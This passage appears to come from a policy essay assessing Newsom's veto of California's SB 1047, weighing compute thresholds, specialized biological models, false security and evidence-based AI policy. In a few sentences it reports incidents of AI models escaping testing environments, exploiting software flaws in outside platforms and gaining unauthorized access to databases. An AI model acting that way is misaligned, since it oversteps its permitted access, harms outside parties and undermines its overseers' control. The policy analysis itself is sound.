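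Federal officials had already treated specialized biological models as a possible danger before Newsom's message. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Model C would have exceeded the biological threshold. The order showed that lawmakers could add a second threshold for such models while keeping the first.

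A separate threshold for narrow scientific models shows that officials were worried about them, but it doesn't show that they are as dangerous as the largest general models. The evidence that persuaded policymakers in 2025 and 2026, such as o3's results on virology questions, was mostly about general-purpose models from leading companies. Governor of California cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Such behavior requires broad planning and programming abilities, which a narrow scientific model normally lacks.

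General and specialized models may also help different people. A general model can explain each step to a novice, while a specialized scientific tool is more useful to someone who already knows what to ask it and how to use the answer. A specialized model could therefore make experts more dangerous, while a general one could increase the number of people who pose a danger. Newsom's claim that small models "may" be as dangerous is hard to refute, but this evidence shows only that it is plausible.

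Even if Newsom was right, that would not mean the law should leave large models unregulated. Heim and Koessler thought other laws could deal with some of the dangerous models that a compute threshold missed, and that most AI rules should not depend on compute.

Newsom's administration eventually moved in this direction. The recommendations his office released in November 2026 include state baseline standards for all AI developers. This is the first of his later proposals that seems to cover the smaller developers whom SB 1047 and SB 53 both left out. His office cited recent incidents and the prospect of AI systems designing their own successors as reasons for the standards, and did not mention specialized models.

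### False security

To test Newsom's prediction of false security properly, researchers would have to ask Californians before and after a law passed whether they thought the state had dangerous AI under control, and compare the answers with those from a state without such a law. They would also have to find out what people thought the law covered, because someone who feels safer now that the largest developers publish their safety plans may be right to.

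SB 53 provides a rough test, since it also covers only the largest models. If the law had given people a false sense of security, pressure for stricter rules should have weakened. But within a year of signing it, Newsom had ordered work on stricter rules, and by November his office was recommending independent testing and an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems.

This counts only a little against the prediction. Officials follow AI policy much more closely than most voters do, and the hacking incidents would probably have created pressure for new rules whatever the public thought of SB 53. The law may also have made some people complacent while leaving others worried.

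A law that covers only some models can do net harm through false confidence, but only if that confidence adds more risk than the law removes. Suppose the covered models pose 80 of 100 units of risk, and the law reduces this by a quarter, or 20 units. False confidence would have to double the 20 units of risk from the other models to cancel the benefit. If the covered models pose only 20 units, the law removes 5, and a rise of just over 6 percent in the remaining 80 would cancel the benefit.

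The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much risk comes from models the bill did not cover. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, a modest amount of complacency could outweigh the bill's benefits. If the largest models pose most of the danger, people would have to become extremely careless to outweigh them. Newsom did not estimate the uncovered risk or the complacency, and the evidence about specialized models is too weak to support either estimate.

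Without such an estimate, the objection would defeat nearly any partial rule. A law on hospitals, for example, could mislead people about clinics. Legislators usually address this by stating clearly what a law leaves out, as they partly did in SB 53, and passing another law later.

A veto does not necessarily make the public's beliefs more accurate either, because people could have placed too much trust in the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies already had in 2024. Even a voter who correctly believes that the state has no rules for frontier AI is no better protected than one who overestimates SB 1047.

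### What a trajectory analysis could have contained

Epoch AI's later study *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives an idea of what an "empirical trajectory analysis" could include. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that rises ever more steeply, to past results on each of four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each curve predicted results that had been held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, mainly because of models trained to reason at length before answering.

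In 2024, the same method might have given the wrong answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined capability index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, only five months before the veto. If the best score had been rising by 8 points a year and sped up to 15.2, after five months it would have been only 3 points above the old trend. By comparison, Epoch AI's estimate for a single later model, Gemini 3 Pro, has an uncertainty range nearly 7 points wide.

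An analyst in September 2024 would therefore have had little chance of detecting the change. On a separate measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete, growth did not speed up until that October, according to Epoch AI. Newsom could have taken reassurance from a report based on the old trend just as progress was accelerating. He could also have learned from it that trends in AI can change quickly, but he did not need a new study to know that, and it is a reason to prepare early.

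Even the meaning of "faster" is uncertain. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no good scale for AI capability exists. An extra point on an AI test need not represent the same improvement at every score, whereas a degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer.

The problem has already appeared in practice. According to Radar Digital, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but measured capability gains did not speed up to match.

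An analysis could have looked at danger more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices try to simulate key steps in a weapons attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. If 5 of 100 novices succeed without it and 15 of 100 succeed with it, the model has tripled the rate, but most people still fail. Newsom would have learned more about whether SB 1047 was necessary from results like these than from a forecast of test scores.

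The companies held much of the other relevant information. Anthropic acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world could not see what was happening there, and published figures on how much of its research was done by AI and how it divided its computing power. Developers usually keep their training compute secret too, so in 2024 Newsom's experts could not have reliably counted the models near the bill's threshold unless the companies had agreed to share that information.

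### Waiting for evidence

The main difficulty with putting evidence first is that some rules help to produce the evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that governments that want evidence about AI should start with those rules. This is a strong argument against Newsom's use of the empirical objection to reject the whole bill, including its disclosure rules. It is a weaker defense of the ban on releasing dangerous models, which would have restricted developers as well as informing the public.

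The 10^26 threshold is itself a reason for caution. Lawmakers chose it with little knowledge of how training methods would change, and leading models soon fell below it. SB 1047 was meant to produce evidence, but it required developers to publish safety protocols only for covered models, so it could have missed the most important evidence and would not necessarily have exposed the mistake.

Ziosi and colleagues, whose advisory group included Ball, report that risks once considered hypothetical have become documented concerns. AI models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. This weakens the claim by some of the bill's opponents that its cyber risks were purely theoretical. But breaking into a database is far less serious than causing $500 million of damage by attacking critical infrastructure, so the incidents do not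 show that SB 1047 defined critical harm at the right level.

Evidence on biological risk has changed less. It still comes mainly from tests of what models know and how much they help people, and experts can disagree about how well test results predict success in a real attack. Waiting for an actual attack would settle the question, but the harm would be unacceptable. Policymakers can learn about cyber risk from incidents that do limited damage, but they may have to act on biological risk using test results alone.
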